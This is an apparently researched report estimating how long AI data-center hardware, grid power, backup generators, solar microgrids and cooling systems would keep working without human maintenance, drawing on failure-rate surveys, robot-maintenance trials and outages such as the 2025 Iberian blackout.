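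Some parts also can't be reused separately. A GPU's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a technician can't move good memory from one GPU to another. In modules that combine a GPU with a CPU, a failure of either can make both unusable. Some server makers use a security feature that permanently ties a processor to their own brand of motherboard, though this matters little in a hall of identical servers.

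Lyu and colleagues point out that a part can look faulty when the problem is in the slot, the circuit board or a dirty connector. A technician who puts a healthy memory module into a bad slot gains nothing and may use up a donor. They also warn that liquid cooling, which the newest racks use, makes repairs significantly slower and harder.

Handling can also break parts. If one move in twenty ruined the GPU, moving all 101 stranded GPUs in the example would ruin about five, which is an acceptable loss. The losses would add up for a part that technicians have to move repeatedly.

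In 2001, US congressional auditors reported that the Navy and Air Force had cannibalized aircraft about 850,000 times in five years, which took about 5.3 million extra hours of maintenance work, or roughly six hours each time. Cannibalization takes more work than an ordinary repair because mechanics have to open up two aircraft instead of one, and the auditors noted that it can damage good parts. Some of that work is restoring the donor aircraft, since mechanics usually expect a new part to arrive eventually. If no new parts are coming, they can skip that step.

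Russian airlines are a closer parallel, since sanctions cut them off from official supplies of Western parts in 2022. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot was taking parts from grounded jets, including a nearly new Airbus A350. The government had advised airlines to use some aircraft for parts so that the rest could fly until at least 2025. But Western parts kept reaching Russia through other countries, so cannibalization alone would have done less to keep the fleet flying.

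### How much capacity this adds or removes

The table below combines the low, central and high GPU failure rates with the matching estimates for shared parts. Its figures apply if power and cooling work, software can use a server with any number of working GPUs, and nothing has begun to wear out.

| Case | GPU failures per year | Servers disabled by shared parts per year | GPUs working after 5 years | Usable with no swapping | Upper limit with swapping |
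| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.5% | 1% | 97.5% | 93% | 97.5% |
| Central | 2% | 3% | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| High | 9% | 10% | 64% | 39% | 64% |

The last column assumes perfect matching and no damage, so real results would fall between the last two columns. In the central case, stranding removes about as much capacity over five years as GPU failures do. Counting only dead GPUs would therefore miss more than half of the loss.

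### Who would do the swapping

In the powered but unattended case, nobody is there to move stranded GPUs, so the column without swapping applies. If people are still around, labor for the swaps is not a serious obstacle. A site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 12,600 stranded GPUs to move over five years at the central rates. At four hours each, which is a guess, that is full-time work for about five technicians. They would need a lot of help to keep the pumps and switchgear running as well.

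Robots are the other option, and most of what operators have published about them concerns network cables and transceivers. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe Microsoft's early prototypes. They say technicians fix a bad optical link in stages, starting by unplugging the transceiver, waiting a few seconds and plugging it back in, which is surprisingly effective. If the fault returns, technicians clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber, then replace the transceiver or the cable, and finally replace the network card or switch.

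Microsoft's robots could do the first two stages. One gripped a transceiver by its pull tab while gently pushing neighboring cables aside, and another took the fiber and transceiver apart, photographed them, cleaned them and put them back together. The operation took a few minutes. Inspecting an eight-core fiber took less than 30 seconds, which is faster than a well-trained person could do it. If the robot couldn't confirm that the parts were clean, it requested human help.

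Hong and colleagues ranked data-center automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. They placed their own work between level 2 (specialized tasks under supervision) and level 3 (complete tasks with limited supervision). They expected a fully self-maintaining data center to be many years away. The biggest obstacles were crowded cables and the variety of parts. A large cloud company uses dozens of transceiver designs, which have standard electrical contacts but differ in the part that a hand or gripper holds.

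Robotic maintenance has progressed since then. *CRAFT*, the web page of Microsoft's robotics group, describes a robot that removes and replaces all the connectors on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. In another demonstration, one arm parts the cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm plugs in a transceiver. The group calls the success rate for the connector work high, but the page gives no percentages for either demonstration.

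Meta is now testing robots in working data centers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), relaying a Wired report, lists their tasks as swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment. The robots come from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB. Techstrong IT adds that the tests are in Iowa and Ohio, and that the robots still depend on human supervision and have trouble with speed, battery life and complicated surroundings.

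Delta's A100s lost their connections more often than they needed replacing, so a robot that could only reseat GPUs might save more of them than a stock of spares would. It is less clear whether today's robots can reseat a GPU inside a densely packed, liquid-cooled server. A GPU module is heavier than a transceiver, and a technician may have to remove a cold plate and apply new thermal material before the GPU will run.

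People still did most of the work in late 2026. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), which describes a test platform for robot hands, reports that installing, routing and replacing cables in data centers commonly requires humans. It shows racks with less than a millimeter between neighboring cables. Microsoft's 2024 robots didn't attempt to lay new fiber between racks. Hong and colleagues note that lifting heavy equipment out of a rack at head height is hard even for a skilled person.

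Assembling new servers in a factory is easier for robots than taking apart old ones. Nvidia and Foxconn have trained robots to assemble critical components of Nvidia's GB300 racks, according to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026). On an assembly line, the same part arrives in the same position each time, with no cables in the way. Some of the skills should still carry over to taking apart a five-year-old server.

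Designing the hardware for robots would make their work much easier. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes this for data centers in space, where technicians can't easily visit. Processors, storage and transceivers would come in cartridges that a simple machine could exchange, as in a tape library, and at least two robot arms could reach every critical part, so one could take over if the other failed. Hong and colleagues also prefer several small, specialized robots to a humanoid, partly because small robots built from common parts are easier to repair. Almost no existing data center has hardware like this, and a company would have to install it before the people left.

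Robots would also need maintenance. If no new parts arrive, technicians or other robots can cannibalize broken robots as they do servers. The number of robots still working will then depend on which type of part runs out first, such as motors, batteries or grippers.

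## Estimating how long the electricity would last

Every estimate so far applies only if the power stays on. If all humans were absent, most sites would lose power within days. The grid would fail first, and a conventional data center would then run on its UPS batteries for a few minutes and on diesel generators for perhaps a day or two.

### What people do to keep a grid running

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When a power station fails and the grid's frequency drops, governors on other turbines raise the turbines' output within seconds, without any action by operators, according to *Essential Reliability Services and the Evolving Bulk-Power System*, a text from the US energy regulator FERC. Over the next few minutes, a control computer adjusts many power stations at once and a dispatcher makes further changes by hand, according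 to PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025). People also plan the next day's output, switch lines in and out to control the voltage, and send out repair crews.

Grids can keep running for a while without their control computers. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), from the body that sets North American reliability standards, counts 220 occasions in three years when a control room lost some of its software. The median loss lasted about an hour, and none of them cut off any customers, power stations or lines, but the staff were still there. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System and Supervisory Control* (2017), by a group of transmission companies, considers losing these computers across several regions for days. People with trucks and telephones would have to do the computers' work, and the companies could not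 keep that up indefinitely.

Without people or working controls, power stations would drift from their planned output. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) simulated this for western North America. When each station's output varied by up to 15%, some major transmission routes became overloaded, even though total supply still matched demand. An overloaded line may shut off, which pushes its current onto other lines and can start a cascade of shutoffs.

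An AI system with access to the control computers might do the dispatcher's job well, but it couldn't move coal or cut back trees. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, lists hot power lines sagging into trees among the causes of the 2003 blackout that affected about 50 million people in the US and Canada.

### How long power stations would run unattended

Nobody seems to have published an engineering model of a whole grid running without staff, and the estimates of "days" that circulate online have little evidence behind them. The most detailed one is in a popular column, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, by SDStaff Una, who had spent many months in power station control rooms and asked other specialists about nuclear plants and gas pipelines.

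| Power station | What would probably stop it | Estimated time unattended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | An unanswered alarm, or empty coal bunkers | 12–18 hours |
| Gas, with a steam stage | A fault that needs an operator | 1–2 days |
| Gas, simple turbine | Loss of pipeline pressure | 1–3 days |
| Nuclear | A fault that needs an operator | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment failure | Days to weeks |

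The amount of fuel on site is a poor guide to how long a plant would run unattended. A nuclear plant can run for 500 days between refuelings, and a coal plant typically has 45 to 60 days of coal in its yard. But bulldozers have to push that coal onto a conveyor, and the bunkers inside hold only about 8 to 24 hours' worth. Coal plants also get a critical alarm that needs some response every one to three hours. The estimate for simple gas turbines has the most direct support because it comes from someone who worked at a plant that ran for three days at a time, with operators doing little more than lowering the output at night and raising it in the morning.

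The stations also depend on each other. SDStaff Una guesses that blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and that most of the US and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. Una wrote the column when coal supplied 51% of US electricity. Coal's share is much smaller now, so today's stations might run longer on average, but the growth of wind and solar has added other ways for a grid to fail.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

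On April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed while their control rooms were fully staffed. The day was mild and mostly sunny, and wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that the problem was high voltage rather than a shortage of power.

Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as coils without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Power lines absorb it when they carry a lot of current, but produce it when they carry little, so the voltage rises on a lightly loaded grid.

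About half an hour before the collapse, power on the grid began to oscillate. Operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports to France, among other steps. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Then solar and wind plants began to disconnect. Spain's rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it, which raised the voltage further and caused others to disconnect. The times below are from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the official investigation.

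| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants start to reduce output, by about 500 megawatts in all |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
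| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens, and the collapse is complete |

The automatic defenses worked as designed but didn't help. They cut off customers when the frequency fell, which disconnected more equipment that was absorbing reactive power. Spain also had reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports that 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 and that there was no time to connect the rest.

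The collapse is mixed evidence about the value of human operators. They were too slow to stop it, and their earlier measures had helped to cause it. Software could have switched the reactors much faster, as it already does for about half of those in France. But a grid without people would probably be prone to the same kind of failure. Demand would drop as factories stopped, leaving the lines lightly loaded. Operators often deal with this at night by switching some lines off, and nobody would be there to do it.

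### Why a blackout does not end by itself

Most large power stations can't start without electricity, because they need it for pumps, fans and controls. Even a nuclear plant that has just shut down normally takes its power from the outside grid, according to the US nuclear regulator NRC. Only a few stations can start from their own batteries or small generators, which is called a *black start*. After a blackout, operators connect each of these stations to a few customers to form an island of power, then join the islands. They have to add supply and demand in small, matched steps, or the island collapses.

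Spain had help from its neighbors. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that a line from France restored power to its first substation ten minutes after the collapse. If people were absent everywhere, France would have no power either. Black starts, in which power stations restart without electricity from the grid, were less reliable. Attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which had to wait for power from neighboring zones, and some power stations and local network companies lost their telephone links. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, running by 15:30. Portugal's operators, who began with black starts at two power stations, finished restoring the transmission grid after about 12 hours, and Spain's finished after about 16.

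It took thousands of trained people most of a day to restart an undamaged grid, even with neighboring grids still working. With nobody to restart it, a grid would probably stay down after its first widespread blackout. A reasonable estimate is that a typical site would have grid power for one day after all human work stopped, with a range from four hours to a week. A data center beside a hydroelectric dam might have power for longer if the dam's generators could keep running after the rest of the grid failed.

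### Gas turbines on the site

A site's own gas turbines depend on the pipeline that feeds them. The specialists consulted for SDStaff Una's column thought most pipelines would hold their pressure for one to three days without people, or less if the blackout also stopped their electrical equipment. On-site turbines would therefore add little time to the power supply if no people were left to run the system.

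Breakdowns matter more if somebody keeps the gas flowing but nobody repairs the turbines. The best figures come from Marqusee and Stringer's 2023 report for the US Department of Defense, *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*. The report recommends assuming that a well-maintained gas turbine above 5 megawatts runs for an average of 3,250 hours before it fails, and a smaller one for 1,040 hours.

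At those rates, half of the large turbines would stop within three months and half of the small ones within one month. Only 7% of the large ones would still be running after a year. Marqusee and Stringer meant their figures for outages of up to two weeks, so applying them to a whole year is a large extrapolation. Software could try restarting stopped turbines, which would clear some failures. But the data come from turbines that operators stopped for maintenance about every five months, and turbines without maintenance should fail sooner.

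### Solar panels with batteries

Solar power needs no fuel deliveries, so it is the on-site supply most likely to outlast the grid. To keep using it after the grid fails, the site must be able to run as a *microgrid*, a small grid that can operate alone, because ordinary solar farms switch off automatically when the main grid fails.

More than 99% of the solar panels would still work after five years, ignoring wear-out, based on Marqusee and Stringer's failure rate of 0.035 per million hours. A central inverter, which turns the direct current from many panels into alternating current, fails about 2,000 times as often, at 74 per million hours. At that rate, half of a site's inverters would fail within 13 months. Published rates for inverters vary by more than a factor of ten, so this could take anywhere from seven months to seven years. Smaller inverters that each serve a few panels should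 last longer, and each failure would disable less of the site.

Batteries supply the power at night. Marqusee and Stringer suggest that a large lithium-ion system runs for an average of 10,000 to 20,000 hours before failing, but they call this rough guidance because the industry has little operating experience. At that rate, half the systems would have failed after 10 to 19 months.

An operator could rely less on the batteries by computing only in daylight. A 140-kilowatt rack needs about 2 megawatt-hours of storage to run through a 14-hour night, but almost none if it stops at sunset. Each stop puts the solder joints through one cycle of cooling and reheating. If the joints survive 5,000 cycles, the made-up figure from the section on derating, they would last about 14 years, or 6 if everything cooled to 25°C overnight. Stopping every night might therefore be better than relying on a battery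 that nobody can repair.

### The UPS batteries

Designers usually size a UPS to carry the full load for about 5 to 15 minutes. That is plenty if the generators work, since a standby diesel generator can take its full load in under 10 seconds, according to the insurer Zurich. At a tenth of the load, the batteries last somewhat more than ten times as long, which is still only a few hours.

The batteries' age matters mainly in the powered but unattended case, when a short interruption might come years after the last inspection. It hardly matters in total absence, because the batteries would be needed within the first days. Lead-acid batteries age even when unused, because their positive plates corrode and sealed types slowly dry out. Heat speeds up both processes, and a common rule of thumb is that running 8 to 10°C warmer halves a battery's life. Operators typically replace sealed lead-acid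 batteries after three to six years. Lithium-ion batteries lose capacity through slow side reactions inside the cells, and typically last ten years or more.

A failed lead-acid battery is easy to miss. The charger holds it at a steady voltage, so it can look normal after losing most of its capacity. A technician finds the fault by measuring the battery's internal resistance or by discharging it. One bad battery can disable many good ones, because a UPS connects them in series. Suppose a string has 40 batteries and each has a 1% chance of an unnoticed internal break. The chance that the whole string works is 0.99^40, or about 67%.

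Lithium-ion systems monitor every cell, so hidden faults are less common. But their electronics may disconnect the whole battery to prevent a fire, and it could then stay disconnected until somebody inspected it.

The computers can still get electricity after the UPS batteries fail if the UPS can pass current through without them. They would crash at each power interruption and restart when power returns. An AI system that saved its work often would lose minutes or hours each time.

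### How often diesel generators fail

A generator can fail to start, or it can start and then stop, so the two risks need separate figures. For well-maintained diesel generators, Marqusee and Stringer recommend assuming a 0.94% chance of failing to start and an average of 1,100 running hours before a failure.

Maintenance greatly affects a generator's reliability. A survey of 147 poorly maintained generators in Hong Kong, which Marqusee and Stringer use for comparison, found a 1.65% chance of failing to start and an average of only 61 running hours before a failure. Such a generator is more likely than not to stop within two days.

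Marqusee and Jenket (2020) calculated in *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* that a single well-maintained generator had an 80% chance of lasting through a two-week outage. Marqusee and Stringer later put the figure at 73%.

Two much larger figures do not measure how long a generator would run without maintenance. Zurich says that diesels typically run for 30,000 hours or more between major overhauls, but they get smaller repairs in between. US Army data show an average of 31,497 calendar hours (3.6 years) between failures, but a standby generator usually runs for less than 100 hours a year.

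### What happens to generators and fuel that nobody tests

Operators normally test standby generators by running them once or twice a month, according to the European Data Centre Association's *Diesel Generators*. Software could start these tests in an empty building, but it couldn't fix any faults they revealed, and each test would burn fuel that nobody would replace.

Dead starter batteries are a leading reason that generators fail to start, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five more reasons generators fail when you need them the most*. These batteries usually last only a few years. If a site installed them all at the same time, they could all fail within a year or two of each other, so having several generators would be little protection. Newer generators that sit idle can also fail to start because fuel drains back into the tank, according to FMLink's *Averting Common Causes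 of Generator Failure (Part 2)*.

Diesel deteriorates in storage. Oxygen reacts with it to form gum and sediment. Water condenses inside the tank and sinks to the bottom, where it rusts the steel. Bacteria and fungi grow where the water meets the fuel and leave a sludge that blocks filters. Wax crystals can also block filters in severe cold. As a common rule of thumb, untreated diesel stays reliable for 6 to 12 months in storage, while fuel that people test, filter and treat can last for several years. An engine may still run on old fuel, but it could stop after an hour because of a clogged filter.

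If all people were gone, the generators would burn their fuel in the first days, before it could spoil. In a building that still had power but was left unattended, bad fuel could stop every generator sharing the tank after three years.

### A worked example

Take a hall that draws 10 megawatts including cooling, enough for about 4,500 GPUs at Fairwater's power per rack. It has six diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each and needs four of them at full load. At full load they burn about 2,600 liters an hour, so a tank of 125,000 liters lasts 48 hours. (The site is made up, but one to three days of fuel is common.)

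For one generator, Marqusee and Stringer multiply the chance that it is not already out of service (99.5%), the chance that it starts, and the chance that it keeps running for t hours:

p(t) = 0.995 × (1 − 0.0094) × exp(−t/1,100)

After 48 hours this is 94.4%. The chance that at least four of the six are still running is

p^6 + 6p^5(1 − p) + 15p^4(1 − p)^2

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures. The table gives the result for well-maintained generators and for ones as poor as Hong Kong's. The last two columns assume that tankers keep delivering fuel but nobody repairs anything.

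| Generators | 48 hours | Two weeks | 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well maintained | 99.7% | 79% | 37% |
| Poorly maintained | 25% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The fuel in the tank limits how long the well-maintained site can run, while engine failures limit the other site. The calculation also assumes that generators fail independently, which is too optimistic. If there were a 2% chance that bad fuel stopped all six, the 99.7% would drop to 97.7%, and most of the remaining risk would come from the fuel.

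The operator could make the tank last about ten days by switching off four-fifths of the load and running one generator at a time. That would spread the same amount of computing over a longer period. Capping H100s at 500 watts would slightly increase the total, because the GPUs would do about 16% more calculation per unit of energy, counting only their own consumption.

### Wear from swings in AI power demand

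All of these failure rates come from equipment with more ordinary loads than AI training. During training, thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating in unison, so the site's power demand swings with them. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. One engineer said that a 1-gigawatt site may briefly draw 1.5 gigawatts.

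Batteries installed to smooth these swings have sometimes needed replacing within weeks or months. Cranks have broken off small gas engines, and cooling systems have worn out early. One interviewee said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks and that the site added batteries to reduce the strain on them. In an unattended building, those batteries would eventually wear out and the turbines would take the full strain again.

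Malik gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how common the damage is. Several of the people quoted sell equipment for smoothing power, which gives them a reason to emphasize the problem. Still, a turbine or battery at a large training site may not last as long as Marqusee and Stringer's averages suggest.

The operator can avoid much of this wear by keeping the load steady. A site that did only inference should have a steadier load, because answering requests doesn't make every GPU start and stop together. Some operators already fill the gaps in training with dummy calculations, which keep consumption level but waste electricity, so a site running on its last tank of diesel would do better to stop training.

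### How long a site would have power in total absence

The figures below are judgments based on the evidence above. They are the time until half of the supply is gone for solar, and the time until the GPUs lose power at full load for the other sites.

| Site | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid only, like the GPUs at Fairwater near Atlanta | 4 hours | 1 day | 1 week |
| Grid, then diesel | 4 hours | 3 days | 10 days |
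| On-site gas turbines | 12 hours | 2 days | 1 week |
| Solar and batteries in a microgrid | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |

The low figure for diesel is for a case in which a shared fault, such as bad fuel, stops all the generators at once. The central figure is one day of grid power plus two days of fuel.

Few large AI sites, if any, could run on their own solar panels and batteries alone. If people were totally absent, nearly all of the world's accelerators would therefore lose power within about ten days. By then, only about one GPU in 400 would have failed, even at the high failure rate of 9% a year.

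## Estimating how long cooling and electrical plant run without scheduled maintenance

If electricity keeps arriving but nobody enters the building, cooling will probably stop first. A typical site might keep at least half of its cooling for nine months to three years, depending on the design. Transformers and switchgear should last much longer. Chillers can break down, but they can also shut off when the voltage dips briefly, and sometimes a person has to restart them.

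### Routine tasks and what happens when nobody does them

The Department of the Army's *Maintenance of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment at C4ISR Facilities* (2005) lists the minimum upkeep for military command sites, which use many of the same machines as data centers. The last two rows of the table come from an older Army electrical manual.

| Equipment | Tasks | Interval | Likely result of skipping them |
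| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling tower | Check water chemistry | 1 week | Scale, corrosion and slime |
| | Clean strainers, nozzles and pan | 1 month | Less water flow |
| Centrifugal chiller | Check oil level and pressures | Every shift | Compressor damage |
| | Change oil filter | 3 months | Bearing wear |
| | Change oil, clean tubes | 1 year | Less cooling, then shutdown |
| Pump | Grease bearings, look for leaks | 1 month | Seized bearings |
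| | Replace mechanical seal | 1 year | Leaks |
| Water pipes | Check strainers for clogs | 1 week | Less water flow |
| Circuit breaker | General service | 1 year | Breaker may not open in a fault |
| Transformer | General service | 2 years | Slow loss of insulation |

These intervals leave a wide margin, so a pump won't seize a month after a missed greasing. Sensors can do many of the checks, including temperature, pressure, vibration and some water chemistry. If an AI system ran the building's controls, the work left undone would be mostly cleaning, greasing, refilling and replacing.

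Cooling towers need the most attention. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so a tower has to drain off concentrated water and take in fresh water. Pumps add chemicals to control scale and bacteria until the chemical tanks run out. Scale then coats the chiller's tubes, and even a light coating can greatly reduce heat transfer. According to the Army's maintenance manual, a gap of more than 4°F (about 2°C) between the outgoing refrigerant and the outgoing water is a sign of dirty tubes. If nobody cleans them, the pressure inside the chiller rises until a safety switch shuts the chiller down.

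Electrical equipment needs maintenance less often. NFPA 70B, the main US standard for this work, requires owners to have a maintenance plan and audit it at least every five years, according to Plant Engineering's *Know when, how to implement electrical maintenance in power equipment*. Maintenance includes thermal imaging, which shows loose connections as hot spots. A camera could detect these in an empty building, but tightening them would still require a person.

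### Failure rates of maintained equipment

The Department of the Army's *Survey of Reliability and Availability Information for Power Distribution* (2006) covers both cooling and electrical equipment. Its researchers visited 162 sites in the early 1990s, mostly power stations and hospitals, and about three-quarters of the sites followed the manufacturers' maintenance schedules. The last column below is the average time between shutdowns for maintenance or repair.

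| Equipment | Failures per hundred per year | Time between shutdowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control system with over 1,000 data points | 85 | 39 days |
| Chiller, all types | 12 | 20 days |
| Large centrifugal chiller | 4.6 | 3 months |
| Cooling tower, without its fans and pumps | 3.2 | 18 days |
| Variable-speed motor drive | 2.2 | 10 years |
| Switchgear | 0.8 | 1 year |
| Pump | 0.6 | 3 months |
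| Liquid-filled transformer | 0.5 | 2 years |

At these rates, a transformer and a set of switchgear have an 88% chance of both lasting ten years. The high failure rate for control systems probably includes many small faults, since the average repair took less than four hours. Still, half of the large control systems would fail in some way within ten months.

The survey's failure rates are the number of failures divided by calendar time, including time when a machine was switched off. Chillers that run all year in a data center may therefore have higher failure rates than those in the table.

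IEEE 493, a standard engineers often cite for failure rates, gives similar results for transformers. ReliaMag's *Electrical equipment failure rate benchmarks* quotes its rate as 0.41 failures per hundred transformers per year. The standard's original survey dates from 1972, and IEEE now lists 3006.8-2018 as its active guide to analyzing such data. For high-voltage circuit breakers, *Utilities are doing too much breaker maintenance* cites an international survey by CIGRE, an association of power engineers, which found that major failures fell from 1.58 to 0.67 per hundred breakers per year with the introduction of modern models insulated with SF6 gas.

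### How much neglect raises the rate

These rates are too low for an empty building. The best data on how much to raise them are for electric motors, which drive the pumps, fans and most compressors.

A 1985 IEEE survey, which CBM Connect summarizes, grouped motors by how often they were serviced. Those serviced at least once a year had 1.2 failures per hundred motors per year, compared with 5.1 for intervals of 13 to 24 months and 8.8 for intervals above 25 months. Some of this sevenfold difference is probably due to other factors, because the sites that serviced their motors every year also had excellent practices in general.

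An IEEE table in the Army's electrical manual gives a smaller effect. It raises a motor's failure rate by 97% for poor maintenance and lowers it by 16% for perfect maintenance, so a poorly maintained motor fails about 2.3 times as often as a perfectly maintained one. IEEE's data on maintenance quality go back to *Report on Reliability Survey of Industrial Plants, Part VI* (1974), which covered 68 plants. But the gap between sites can be even wider than the 1985 survey suggests. Efficient Plant reports that in a study of 4,797 motors, yearly failure rates were about 0.8% at the best sites and 9.3% at the worst.

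None of these studies followed motors that got no maintenance at all. The Army's survey describes sites with below-average maintenance as having dirty filters, squeaky bearings and rags tied around leaky valves, so someone was still attending to leaks at those sites. A reasonable central assumption is that neglect triples the failure rate of cooling machinery, averaged over the first few years, with a high estimate of seven times the normal rate. The Hong Kong survey in the last section showed that standby generators can do even worse.

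The evidence for circuit breakers is more mixed. *Effect of Historical Trends, Equipment Age, and Maintenance on Circuit Breaker Failure* (Barriga and Thompson, 2019) found that failure rates respond to preventive maintenance "often counterintuitively". Many breakers fail after maintenance because technicians reassemble them incorrectly.

A breaker that stays closed needs very little upkeep, but it may not open when a fault occurs. Dust, hardened grease and corrosion can jam the opening mechanism, according to EC&M's *Maintaining low voltage power circuit breakers*. If a small breaker doesn't open, a larger one upstream has to, which cuts off more of the building. High-voltage breakers can also leak the gas that insulates them. For most of the eight utilities in EPRI's *Maintenance Work Order Classification*, adding gas or fixing leaks made up 40–55% of the repair work on these breakers.

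### Coolant that nobody tests

The liquid that cools AI racks is often water mixed with about 25% propylene glycol and small amounts of protective chemicals. It has to stay clean because the channels inside a cold plate can be about as narrow as a human hair.

Inhibitors in the coolant protect the copper from corrosion by forming a thin film on it. The inhibitors run out over time, and the glycol speeds this up by slowly reacting with oxygen to form acids. Once the film breaks down, copper dissolves and may settle as particles elsewhere in the loop. If the loop also contains aluminum, the two metals act like the poles of a battery, and the aluminum corrodes quickly.

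Few bacteria can grow in coolant that is a quarter glycol. Topping up the loop with plain water can dilute the coolant enough for bacteria to feed on the glycol and form slime.

Filters catch particles and slime before they reach the cold plates. As a filter clogs, the pumps have to run faster to maintain the flow, and eventually they reach their limit. A technician can easily change a filter, but software can at best switch to a spare.

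A large rack can leak at any of its dozens of hose connections, because their rubber seals harden with age and heat. A little water also escapes through the walls of the hoses. A reservoir makes up for small losses until it is empty, and then the pumps start to draw in air. If there is a bigger leak, a sensor may close the rack's valves to protect the neighboring racks.

It is unclear how long an AI coolant loop would keep working without maintenance, because operators haven't published records of loops that nobody maintained. The Army's maintenance manual recommends testing diesel engine coolant every month and replacing it every year, but conditions in an engine are harsher. Microsoft's figure of more than six years for Fairwater's first fill of coolant presumably depends on regular testing and filter changes. A reasonable guess is that a neglected loop would lose much of its flow after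 three years, with a range of one to six.

### How fast a dense rack overheats

When the coolant stops moving, the heat stays in the liquid and metal close to the chips. Their temperature rises at a rate of

heat / (mass × specific heat)

A 140-kilowatt rack puts about 119 kilowatts into its coolant. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its cold plates and nearby pipes contain 10 kilograms of coolant and 50 kilograms of copper. Warming the coolant by 1°C takes about 42 kilojoules and warming the copper takes about 19, for a total of 61. If the coolant stops flowing while the rack keeps running, the temperature therefore rises by 119/61, or nearly 2°C per second. Chips that were 20°C below their limit would reach it in about ten seconds. With three times as much coolant and copper, they would take about 30 seconds.

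A data hall takes longer to overheat if the pumps keep running and only the chillers stop, because all the water in the building's loop absorbs the heat. The table shows this for a 10-megawatt hall, again with made-up water volumes.

| Failure | Water absorbing the heat | Time to warm by 20°C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No flow through one rack | 10 liters, plus copper | 10 seconds |
| Chillers stop, pumps run | 50,000 liters | 7 minutes |
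| Same, with a storage tank | 550,000 liters | 77 minutes |

Software can extend these times by shedding load. At a tenth of the heat, 50,000 liters would last 70 minutes instead of seven.

Overheating should destroy few chips, because they slow down and then switch themselves off. They could run again if the cooling came back.

### Australia East, August 2023

On August 30, 2023, an electrical storm caused a brief voltage dip at a Microsoft data center near Sydney. Two of its halls shared seven chillers, five running and two on standby. The dip stopped all five running chillers, and only one standby chiller worked, according to the company's preliminary report, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The times below are in UTC and come from Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023).

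| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:41 | Voltage dips |
| 08:43 | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 10:30 | Monitoring shows storage and database failures |
| 11:15 | Repeated restarts have not stabilized the chillers |
| 11:34 | Microsoft decides to shut down both halls |
| 20:29 | All but two database nodes are back |

Some services were offline for up to 46 hours during Microsoft's Azure outage in Sydney (Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*). Microsoft at first said that its night team of three was too small to restart the chillers in time, and it increased the team to seven (DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*). It later said that the original team would have been enough if it had restarted the chillers in an order based on their load, and that the count of three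 left out some people on site (DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels*).

People did not cause the voltage dip, and they were slow to fix the fault, partly because they had the wrong procedure. Microsoft's revised account suggests that an automated building might recover from a similar fault, because software can follow a restart sequence. That would work only if the chillers accepted remote commands and none needed repair, and the standby unit that didn't work suggests that some would need it.

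The halls also lasted nearly three hours before Microsoft decided to shut them down. Racks at Fairwater's density would probably have had only minutes.

### A UPS fault that stopped the chillers at Brookhaven

Cooling can also fail because of the equipment that protects the power supply. When an inverter in one UPS blew at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), all three sets of chillers and water pumps stopped. Staff shut down computers to reduce the heat, traced the fault, connected the circuits directly to the grid, and restarted the cooling. Software could have shut down the computers and perhaps operated the switches, if the switches had motors.

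### CyrusOne, November 2025

CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, halted trading for more than ten hours in late November 2025 after cooling failed at a data center in Aurora, Illinois. The data center's owner, CyrusOne, told Bloomberg that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather (*CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). This overloaded the cooling system, and the temperature rose.

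Many operators aim for 99.999% availability, according to Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025). That allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so the ten-hour CyrusOne outage used more than a century's allowance.

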